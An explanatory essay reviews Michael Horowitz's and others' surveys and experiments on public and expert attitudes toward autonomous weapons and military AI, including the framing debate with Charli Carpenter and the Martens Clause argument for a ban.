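# Michael Horowitz's surveys of public and AI researcher attitudes to military AI

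## Why does it matter what the public thinks of autonomous weapons?

Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who has written on how armed forces take up new technology, in books such as *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). At the Pentagon, he directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and served as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. Since 2016 he has published surveys of attitudes toward weapons that choose their own targets and toward other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). He began with an experiment on the American public. Later, he and co-authors studied whether opposition to such weapons is a moral conviction and which military work AI researchers object to.

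These surveys are relevant to law as well as politics. Groups that want a treaty banning autonomous weapons argue that the public finds the weapons morally unacceptable and that international law gives this judgement some weight. If they are right about the law, it matters whether the public does reject the weapons and how easily it would change its mind.

### What an autonomous weapon is

In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Horowitz (2016) uses nearly the same definition in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, as do most campaigners. Remotely piloted drones do not meet it, because a pilot, perhaps on another continent, still chooses what to hit and when to fire. Semi-autonomous weapons do not meet it either, because a person picks the target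 and the machine does the rest. Horowitz's example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that steers itself by radar after the pilot has decided to launch it.

Some weapons already in service are autonomous or nearly so. More than two dozen armed forces protect ships and bases with close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally an operator identifies each threat and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator can switch to an automatic mode in which the computer does both unless the operator overrides it. Israel's Harpy goes further. It loiters in the air until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or the roof of a school. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

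Horowitz sorts possible autonomous weapons by scale: single munitions, platforms such as an aircraft that hunts for people on its own, and systems that would plan whole operations. He thinks critics may overstate the danger of munitions, but takes worries about platforms and planning systems more seriously.

Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons. It includes logistics, surveillance and software that suggests targets to an officer, none of which is an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides to strike.

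Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definition of "autonomous weapon" remains in dispute. This is a nuisance for lawyers and a bigger one for pollsters, because one respondent may picture a ship's missile defence and another a humanoid robot from a film.

### From public opinion to a ban

The legal argument for a ban goes back to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, where great powers and smaller states could not agree on how much authority an occupying army should have. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a clause as a compromise. Under the modern version of the Martens Clause, from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers keep the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

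Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, uses the Martens Clause to argue against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has pressed for a ban since 2013. It argues that the clause applies because no treaty has specific rules for autonomous weapons, although existing law requires every weapon to respect general principles, such as the distinction between soldiers and civilians. To determine what the public conscience dictates, Human Rights Watch looks at the opinions of the public and of governments. Majorities in several polls had opposed the weapons, scientists and religious leaders had condemned them, and by July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban. Human Rights Watch concludes that the weapons offend the public conscience and that states should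 therefore prohibit them by treaty.

Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it is a reminder that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, and anyone who thinks a weapon illegal must still point to a rule of customary law. Britain argued for this reading in a 1990s case on nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice. On the broadest reading, a weapon is unlawful if it conflicts with the public conscience. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, treating conscience as a guide for interpreting doubtful rules. The campaigners do not need the broadest reading, since they are asking for a new treaty, not a court ruling. They can also cite precedent. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, after a debate in which participants appealed to the clause. The preamble to the 1997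 treaty against antipersonnel mines mentions the public conscience "as evidenced by the call for a total ban".

Inferring the public conscience from a poll is more open to challenge. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, attended the 2014 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva as a consultant to Article 36, an organisation allied with the campaign. She reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that opponents of a ban there called public opinion fickle, divided and easy to manipulate, and said it may rest on self-interest or on fears created by hype. She answered that these are empirical claims. If the public conscience matters, researchers can measure it and test whether it rests on principle or self-interest.

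Polls are only part of Human Rights Watch's case against autonomous weapons. It gives more weight to the considered statements of experts, and it argues separately from the principles of humanity, an argument no survey result could refute. It also urges states to speak out against the weapons to develop the public conscience further, which suggests it accepts that this conscience can change.

Public opinion would matter even without the Martens Clause. Elected governments lose support when they buy or use weapons that their voters find repugnant, but they have room to go ahead if voters would accept the same weapons to keep their own soldiers alive. The political effect of an attitude depends on how many people hold it, how strongly they hold it, and whether they would still hold it in a war, regardless of whether it counts as conscience.

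### What the polls found

Carpenter supplied some of the early evidence herself. In May 2013, a month after the campaign's launch, the polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 American adults, matched to the population on traits such as age, race, education and party. She asked what they thought of weapons that could operate with no human involved in the decision to kill, and had them explain their answers in their own words. On the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva, she reported that 55% were opposed, 26% were in favour (10% strongly) and 18% were not sure. According to her university's announcement, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 39% were strongly opposed and the margin of error was 3.6 points. In answer to a second question, 53% supported the campaign for a ban, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

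In comments on Carpenter's survey, supporters mostly said they wanted to protect American troops. Hardly any argued, as some experts do, that machines would commit fewer war crimes because they don't feel rage or fatigue. Among opponents, three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians, and very few people mentioned a robot uprising. Others worried about malfunctions, hackers or a future tyrant. Many who answered "not sure" leaned towards caution in their explanations. These comments are decent evidence against the claim that the opposition is all hype, although this depends on how Carpenter sorted the free-text answers.

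Carpenter also found that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, at 73%. That figure deserves little weight, because a sample of 1,000 that mirrors the adult population can include very few of them. The 63% among veterans is somewhat more reliable.

The broadest figures come from Ipsos, a market research company commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In December 2020 Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about the use of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch reported that 62% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were not sure. Two years earlier, in 26 of the same countries, the figures were 61%, 22% and 17%. Opposition rose with age, from 54% of those aged 18 to 35 to 68% of those aged 50 to 64. Support was higher among men (26%) than women (16%). In ten of the 28 countries the sample represented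 only a wealthier, more connected part of the population.

Ipsos also asked opponents what concerned them most, and 66% chose the answer that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", while 53% chose the lack of accountability and 42% technical failure. Ipsos supplied the moral reason in language close to the campaign's own, whereas Carpenter's respondents had to use their own words. The two surveys still had similar results, which makes it harder to attribute those results to either method. But both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and people who have since watched drones being used in battle may think differently.

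Such majorities also do not bind governments, and even a lopsided poll puts little pressure on them when few voters think about the subject. Turkey had the second-highest opposition in the 2020 poll, at 73%, yet the International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* lists it among ten states that have consistently resisted a binding treaty.

### What a survey experiment can add

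A poll records answers to one wording of a question at one moment. A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of the question. Suppose a town wants to know whether its residents would accept speed cameras. It sends a questionnaire to 1,000 of them, randomly assigning each person one of two versions. About half read only "Do you support speed cameras on Mill Road?", which is the baseline condition. The others first read that cars injured three children on that road last year, then answer the same question. Say 40% of the first group answer yes, and 58% of the second.

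Random assignment made the two halves alike, on average, in everything except that one sentence, so the sentence must account for the 18-point gap, give or take about six points for sampling error. An ordinary poll would have produced only one of the two figures, without showing how much the answer depended on the wording. The experiment cannot show which figure is the residents' real opinion, or whether the gap would persist after a counterargument or a month's delay.

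Carpenter's 2013 survey included a small experiment of this kind. Critics had accused groups like Human Rights Watch of using the phrase "killer robots" to scare people, so she randomly gave some respondents that phrase and others "fully autonomous weapons". She found no significant difference. With about 500 people per version, chance could produce a gap of several points, so her test rules out a large effect of the label but not a modest one. Because it changed only the name, the test also did not show how people would answer after hearing a reason to use the weapons. Horowitz tested this in his 2016 experiment, which Carpenter criticized.

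### Where the rules stand

The diplomatic talks take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose preamble contains the Martens Clause. States began to discuss autonomous weapons there in 2014 and opened formal talks in 2017. On November 21, 2026 they agreed to work out new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

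The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one state can hold up the rest. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should prepare for talks outside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had given no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and a similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems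 that defend bases and ships by shooting at incoming objects rather than people.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the key phrase about human judgement has never been clearly defined. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase and the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

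President Trump had already ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the department met the deadline. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a new command for the weapons. Vincent (2026) reported on the plans in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

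Horowitz supports military AI as long as humans remain responsible and accountable for what it does. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he called an update of the directive sensible, given the pace of the technology, but added that everything would depend on its substance. He also noted that the directive had drawn much public scrutiny for a document meant for internal bureaucratic use, and suggested that the Pentagon might use the update to make it easier for the public to understand.

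## Does opposition to autonomous weapons depend on how they are presented?

Horowitz presented his first polling results to diplomats at a CCW meeting in Geneva in April 2015. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he was an adjunct senior fellow, posted his slides as *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). His results differed from those of earlier polls. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro recounted in a reply at the same meeting, *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, that Horowitz attributed the difference to the context he had given respondents.

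People's answers can depend on the context in the question because the term "autonomous weapons" covers very different weapons. Carpenter asked about using autonomous weapons in war generally. People asked about defending ships and bases would think of the automatic guns that already do this, and a person can approve of those guns and still object to an aircraft that searches for people to attack.

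Support also depends on the alternative offered. A poll that asks people to choose between sending autonomous weapons and sending soldiers, who might die, does not show how they would choose between an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted drone, which also keeps troops out of danger. A 2022 experiment described in *Algorithmic Aversion* gave Americans that second choice for a strike on insurgents. Among those who saw no figures on the risk of hitting civilians, 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

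### The 2016 experiments

Horowitz followed the survey with two experiments on the American public, published in *Research & Politics* as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He thought Carpenter had asked about the weapons "in a vacuum". Her respondents might have disliked weapons in general rather than autonomy in particular, and without a scenario they might have pictured the Terminator.

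Jason Millar, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, and AJung Moon, a roboticist then at the University of British Columbia, describe much of Horowitz's survey design in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a critique of polling on autonomous weapons. In the baseline condition, respondents read that drones have a human pilot, whereas autonomous weapons "can independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". They then answered the question "Would you approve or disapprove of the United States developing autonomous weapon systems?"

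The first experiment had four other conditions, which combined two purposes (protect or attack) with two levels of performance (more effective than the alternatives or not more effective). In the "Protect + More Effective" condition, respondents read the same description and said whether they would approve if the weapons protected US personnel on ships and bases from foreign militaries and militant groups better than other options did. Unlike adding one long favourable scenario, crossing purpose with performance lets a researcher see whether people respond to the mission, to the promise of better results, or only to both together.

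Writing on Duck of Minerva in March 2016, Carpenter criticised the article and reported baseline figures of 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. She pointed out that these confirmed her own finding that opponents outnumbered supporters. Horowitz agreed in his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, and treated the similarity as a reason to trust his results despite his convenience sample.

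Horowitz found support 12 points higher than Carpenter had, and opposition was no longer a majority. The sample or the wording may explain the difference. Carpenter asked how people felt about a trend toward using the weapons, while Horowitz asked whether their own country should develop them, and some people want their country to own weapons they hope it will never use. Recruiting people because they are easy to reach distorts the baseline figure more than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, although the wider public might react more or less strongly than these respondents did.

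Horowitz reported that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, but it is hard to tell from the debate that followed how much it rose. In his reply, Horowitz wrote of "significantly more public support" but gave no percentages. Carpenter described the same respondents as "somewhat less averse". *Algorithmic Aversion* reports that opposition weakens "substantially" when the weapons offer more military utility than the alternatives. A statistically significant shift is hard to attribute to chance, but it can be small if there are enough respondents. A shift of five points would change the politics of the issue little, while one of 25 points would make a contested weapon popular.

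Carpenter gave one figure for opinion after priming, which means introducing an idea to respondents before they answer. She wrote that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even when told to assume that the weapons were necessary and effective. This is hard to believe. It exceeds the 48% who opposed the weapons at all in the baseline condition, and the 39% who were strongly opposed in her own survey, which presented no arguments in the weapons' favour. For the figure to be right, a scenario that increased support would also have had to create new opponents and make nearly all opponents strongly opposed. She may have mistaken a figure for all opposition, perhaps from one of the less favourable conditions, for one measuring strong opposition. Horowitz did not address the figure in his reply. It should not count as evidence that half the public will oppose these weapons whatever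 the circumstances.

Horowitz concluded that "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual" and that it was therefore "too early" to say, based on that opposition, that the weapons violate the public conscience. He did not claim that the public approves of the weapons or that they are lawful, and he said that the article neither supported nor opposed a ban.

Other surveys also suggest that support rises when rivals are developing the same weapons. Brookings Institution researchers asked adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, a broader question than one about autonomous weapons; 30% supported it and 39% opposed it. If adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45% supported the United States doing so and 25% opposed it. Gallup has since found that Americans' support for AI-enabled weapons depends on other nations developing them first. In a later lecture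 at Colgate University, Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries have the technology, according to the student newspaper's report, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That seems too strong, because a quarter of the Brookings respondents were still opposed.

### Autonomy or the mission?

Horowitz's first critic was Asaro, who spoke in Geneva for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. Asaro argued that Horowitz had conflated people's views on autonomy with their wish to protect troops and defend themselves. If a question contains both, people may say yes because they want to protect troops, even if they don't support autonomy.

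Asaro also disputed that Horowitz's results differed from earlier ones because the earlier surveys lacked context. A poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group that Moon co-founded, had given respondents in several countries more context than Horowitz did and let them compare autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones. As in Horowitz's survey, the most common reason for supporting the weapons was to save their own soldiers. But the main reason for rejecting them was that machines should not make decisions about life and death.

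Millar and Moon illustrated the problem with an invented question: "Should your government develop and use phased cyclotrons to guard against terrorism?" Anyone keen to stop terrorism can answer yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron would do. Answers to the same question about autonomous weapons may be just as uninformative about attitudes to the technology. Millar and Moon found the same fault in a 2012 poll by *The Washington Post* and ABC News, which asked about drone strikes on terrorist suspects. The newspaper reported that Americans love drones, but Millar and Moon thought the poll had instead shown that Americans love getting rid of terrorist suspects.

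Millar and Moon also worried that a scenario about attacks on troops might make respondents angry, and anger affects moral judgement. In one laboratory study, people who had just watched a bully beat up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for someone else's negligence. Calling a weapon a protector may also make people sympathise with it, as they do with robots that have names and life stories. But these experiments are very different from a survey question about naval bases, and Millar and Moon concede that nobody has shown how much such effects matter in polls on weapons.

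The cyclotron argument is more damaging, because none of the conditions that Millar and Moon list for the first experiment puts a different weapon in the same role. Horowitz could compare protecting with attacking, and better performance with performance that was no better, but he could not tell whether the promise to protect sailors would have raised support for a remotely operated gun just as much. Millar and Moon partly defend him, saying that being more effective than every other option is a feature of the technology, so mentioning it does direct attention to autonomous weapons. But their own example weakens this defence, because phased cyclotrons that worked better than anything else would presumably gain support too, even though respondents would know no more about what they were approving.

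Horowitz made a similar criticism of Carpenter's survey. Her question did not distinguish pacifists, who oppose autonomous weapons because they are weapons, from people who object only to the autonomy. Randomly assigning people to judge either an autonomous weapon or a remotely operated one in an identical mission would address both problems. An earlier survey by Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin came close to this design. It asked the same people the same questions about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot, but always in that order, so respondents may have come to think of the robot as a kind of soldier. Horowitz left comparisons with other weapons to future research.

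So Horowitz's figures are a poor guide to what people think of autonomy itself, but a better one to politics, which was his stated interest. A government that wants these weapons will describe them as a way to save its soldiers' lives, and voters will judge the weapon and the mission together. The experiments also bear on how absolute the opposition is. Anyone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill a person should oppose these weapons regardless of the mission or how well they perform. If support rises with the promise of better performance, some opponents do not hold that belief, or do not hold it firmly. This inference is less certain in the protective scenarios, because a respondent who imagined a ship shooting down missiles could approve without accepting that machines may kill people.

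### Scenarios that favour the weapons

Carpenter also had a simpler complaint, that the experiment was unfair because Horowitz had told people about the possible benefits of the weapons and none of the drawbacks. Her own respondents had volunteered many drawbacks in 2013, such as civilian deaths and machines running out of control, and she thought an even-handed experiment would have tested those too. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to object if she had frightened people with stories of malfunctioning robots and then reported overwhelming opposition.

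Horowitz denied the bias, pointing out that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. This answer is weak because a weapon that is no more effective than others is different from one that kills the wrong people. His better answer was that Carpenter had already shown that the public tended to oppose the weapons, so Horowitz presented them more favorably to see whether the opposition would weaken. If it had not, that would have been strong evidence of a deep objection. He left out scenarios in which the weapons were worse because he expected them to increase opposition, and he agreed that someone should test this.

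That reasoning justifies using arguments for the weapons to test whether opposition can weaken. This design cannot show where opinion would settle after a public debate, in which people would hear about both the soldiers saved and the civilians killed. If Horowitz was right about the effect of unfavourable scenarios, his findings are compatible with opposition ending up higher than 48%.

Carpenter drew a parallel with nuclear weapons. Horowitz had been inspired by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who found Americans more willing to use nuclear weapons first when a scenario gave them a military reason. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein later repeated the study and found that support depended heavily on how many civilians would die. Carpenter said that the original researchers had not bothered to measure this, but a reader of the blog corrected her. In one of the original scenarios,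 a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a laboratory in Syria, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Of the people who read this, 39% still preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it. The parallel therefore supports her demand that surveys state the harms, but gives little reason to expect that doing so would restore a taboo.

She returned to the problem in research on the laws of war. She and her colleague Alexander Montgomery repeated another team's survey using the most neutral question they could devise, and got what she considered a more accurate result. They found that Americans were more willing to go along with war crimes when nobody had mentioned the Geneva Conventions, as UMass Amherst reported. A related article, *Breaking Bad* (2020), presents evidence that merely asking people for their preferences about war crimes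 worsens their understanding of the rules. This is a problem for such experiments, though it applies less directly to autonomous weapons, which have no specific treaty rule to misremember. The finding about the Geneva Conventions also supports Horowitz's argument, because it is another case of opinion changing with the information people are given.

Probably no question on this subject is free of framing. Carpenter began by telling people that "several nations are developing" such weapons, and mentioning foreign programmes raised support in the Brookings survey. If the phrase had any effect, it probably lowered the opposition she found. Her second question described the campaign for a ban as seeking human involvement in every decision to take a life, which sounds hard to oppose. Both questions are much more neutral than Horowitz's scenarios, but not quite as free of priming as she thought.

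### Opinion and conscience

The most serious disagreement was over whether a survey experiment can reveal anything about conscience. Carpenter held that the public conscience consists of what people think is right, and that Horowitz had measured when they would set it aside for practical reasons. She compared his scenarios to the familiar ticking-bomb scenario, in which the survey question assumes that torture will make the prisoner talk. Hearing this makes some people more willing to allow torture. But a moral norm can survive even if some people abandon it under pressure. Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators found that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when the questions favoured it.

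Carpenter is right that a shift in opinion does not disprove a norm. But pollsters had repeatedly found a majority in the torture polls over several years, and the research on autonomous weapons had no comparable finding in 2016. Horowitz's baseline showed more opponents than supporters, but not a majority. Without the doubtful 50% figure, Carpenter had no evidence that a majority would hold under his scenarios.

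Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He also questioned the line between moral and practical reasons, arguing that weighing costs and benefits is a way of reaching a moral judgement, unless one reads a Kantian rule against judging acts by their consequences into the Martens Clause. This is a fair point about Carpenter's data. Most supporters of the weapons gave the protection of American troops as their reason. She counted this as a matter of national interest, so she could conclude that conscience favoured caution. Many people would say that a country has a moral duty not to waste its soldiers' lives. If that counts as conscience, her respondents were divided on moral grounds as well.

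Horowitz also doubted her method. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, and political scientists have long suspected that such respondents make up an opinion on the spot, which the scholar John Zaller calls a "non-attitude". Asking them to explain themselves may not help, because moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words. This was one reason Horowitz tested how far respondents' answers depended on what they already knew. But non-attitudes weaken his results as well. If people had no real opinion to begin with, one sentence can easily change their answer, and that tells us little about whether it would change a considered conviction.

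Carpenter responded in the comments below Horowitz's published reply. She did not object to survey experiments in general, and she conceded that it might be too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, since the evidence was mostly American and polls are a crude tool. But she thought his experiment had no bearing on the question, because it had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". Horowitz accepted Asaro's view that public attitudes are only one component of the public conscience. By the end, he and Carpenter mainly disagreed about whether his experiments were themselves a reason for caution.

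Horowitz's experiments give good grounds to doubt that majority opposition to autonomous weapons is reasonably stable. This weakens the case of campaigners who cite a poll majority as proof of what the public conscience dictates. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the public has no moral objection. In the questions that Millar and Moon reproduce, people said whether they approved of developing the weapons, not whether they thought them wrong, and someone can approve of something and still feel guilty about it.

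A sample of Americans also cannot show what humanity thinks, as both of them recognised. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues have since run such experiments in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026). Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although overall support was highest in China.

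## Is the opposition a moral conviction or a judgement about results?

In 2016 Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about people who accept a weapon once it promises better results. Carpenter thought they were setting their consciences aside, while Horowitz thought that weighing results could itself be a moral judgement. He later developed this idea with Sarah Maxey, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago. In *Morally opposed?* (2026), Horowitz and Maxey separate two questions. The first is whether a person holds an attitude as a moral conviction, meaning as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or usefulness. The second is whether the attitude concerns what the weapon inherently is or what would happen if armies used it.

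### Four kinds of reasoning

The two questions together give four kinds of reasoning. Imagine four people who all tick "oppose" in a poll on autonomous weapons.

A nurse believes that a machine must never choose to kill a person, because it cannot understand what it is taking away. She has a moral conviction about the weapon itself, so evidence that it hits fewer civilians does not answer her objection. Her attitude should therefore be the most stable of the four.

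A teacher also thinks the weapons are wrong, but because he expects them to mistake farmers for fighters. His moral conviction is about results, so although he is unlikely to stop caring about civilians, he could change his mind about the weapons if he came to believe that they make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do. He might even conclude that it is wrong not to use them.

An engineer expects the weapons to break down or to fail when an enemy jams them. This is a judgement about results that a successful trial could reverse, so her attitude should be the least stable.

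The last of the four, a shopkeeper, dislikes computers making important decisions, and he wouldn't get into a driverless taxi either. He objects to something inherent in the technology, but he doesn't think the weapons are morally wrong. Trial results would not reassure him, although his dislike could fade as he got used to such machines.

In a working paper of the same title, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) contrasted morality with effectiveness and named four types that roughly match these people: "moral instinct", "moral outcome", "operational outcome" and "technology skeptics".

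Horowitz and Maxey tested the theory in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a national survey of American adults to which university teams can add their own questions. They found that moral conviction was widespread, that opponents reasoned in different ways, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

The finding about civilians affects what campaigners can claim about the public conscience. They can fairly say that many people see autonomous weapons as a moral issue, but not that all these people share the nurse's objection, because the teacher's moral concern could one day count in favour of the weapons. In 2016, Horowitz himself doubted that people can put their moral attitudes into words. That doubt also applies to his later work, because surveys can sort people's reasoning only by the answers they give.

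### When the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested how much results matter by varying them. The 999 Americans surveyed for *Algorithmic Aversion* in June 2022 read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander has intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a drone whose human pilot picks the target, or one whose computer program does. Either would keep the UN troops out of danger, and either might hit civilians by mistake. Both drones have the same mission, which avoids the main fault that Millar and Moon found in Horowitz's scenarios.

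Only 7% of respondents who received no further information chose the autonomous drone. The rest also read figures, supposedly from earlier operations, on how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. Some read that both drones were equally likely to make this mistake, and others that the remote-controlled drone was slightly or much more likely to make it.

Rosendorf and his colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the share of respondents who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not. Telling respondents that the risks were equal doubled these odds compared with giving no figures. Telling them that the remote-controlled drone was slightly riskier made the odds ten times higher than when the risks were equal. Starting from the 7% who chose the autonomous drone without figures, this implies that roughly 13% chose it when the risks were equal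 and about 60% when it was slightly safer. Making it much safer added only a few points, which may have been due to chance.

So a modest difference in error rates moved nearly half of the respondents. But about a third still preferred the human pilot after reading that this choice put civilians at much greater risk. These respondents are the most likely to be reasoning like the nurse, although some may not have believed the figures.

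Respondents had to pick one drone, so when the risks were equal, even a slight preference for a human pilot was enough to determine their choice. The result for equal risks therefore doesn't show that 87% deeply object to autonomy.

The 7% figure also partly reflects a judgement about results. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the scenario without risk figures and estimated the risks themselves. On average they put the chance of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Many people who chose the human pilot in the main experiment said a person would be better at telling civilians from insurgents. Others said that a decision to kill should come from a human, or that humans have compassion and computers don't. Such comments often mix moral reasons with judgements about results. One respondent thought the autonomous drone was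 more likely to kill innocent people because only a human could make the moral choice not to fire.

The team also looked for two objections common in the academic debate, one of which is that nobody could be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. Telling some respondents in the equal-risk scenario that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by such a drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

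The other objection is that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. A month after the experiment, 836 of the original respondents answered questions on this, such as whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also judged an imaginary machine that executes prisoners. People who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was weaker when that drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% thought it less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to, while 71% saw no difference in dignity. Many Americans seem to have a moral objection to autonomous killing that the word "dignity" doesn't capture.

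*Algorithmic Aversion* classes worries about accidents as "consequentialist" and worries about dignity as "moral". That contrast is too sharp in Horowitz and Maxey's terms. Someone who switches drones to spare villagers may be acting on a moral conviction, so the size of the shift does not show that people had no such conviction.

### Other countries and other enemies

People may be more willing to approve of any weapon when the enemy is a group like Boko Haram. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this with a four-country experiment in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect, so the American results are less likely to have depended on hatred of terrorists.

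The preference for a human pilot may not be universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 Japanese survey by Arai and Matsumoto. Their respondents cared more about protecting civilians than about protecting soldiers, but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. In the Open Roboethics poll, by contrast, 71% wanted their country to fight with remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones. The Japanese survey may have missed a real preference, but its result is a reason not to assume that the American 7% applies to people in general.

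### Weapons beside other uses of AI

Some opposition to autonomous weapons may come from a general distrust of machines. One way to test this is to ask people about weapons alongside civilian technology. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz and his colleagues surveyed representative samples of American adults in 2018 and 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. In the words of their subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". If that is right, wider use of AI in daily life will not necessarily make people more comfortable with its use in war.

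*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compared attitudes to different military uses of AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

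The autonomous defence system had the lowest rating in every country. Lethality and autonomy seem to matter most when combined. Among the non-lethal uses, Americans rated the drones that disrupt communications at 4.99, slightly below the evacuation advice at 5.15. Among the lethal uses, their ratings fell from 4.83 for suggesting attacks to 4.31 for the autonomous defence system. These are different tasks, so autonomy may not explain the whole drop, but respondents do not seem to dislike automation in itself.

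Respondents also rated, again from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table shows their average agreement alongside their ratings of the most and least popular American uses.

| Country | Machines must never decide on life and death without human control | Autonomous system that destroys enemy units | AI that finds supply routes in satellite images |
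|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 | 5.08 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 | 5.33 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 | 5.04 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 | 5.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 | 5.19 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 | 5.30 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 5.50 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 | 5.40 |

Taken literally, the first two columns are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed strongly that machines must never do this, then rated a system that apparently does it just above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Only Britain's average was below the midpoint.

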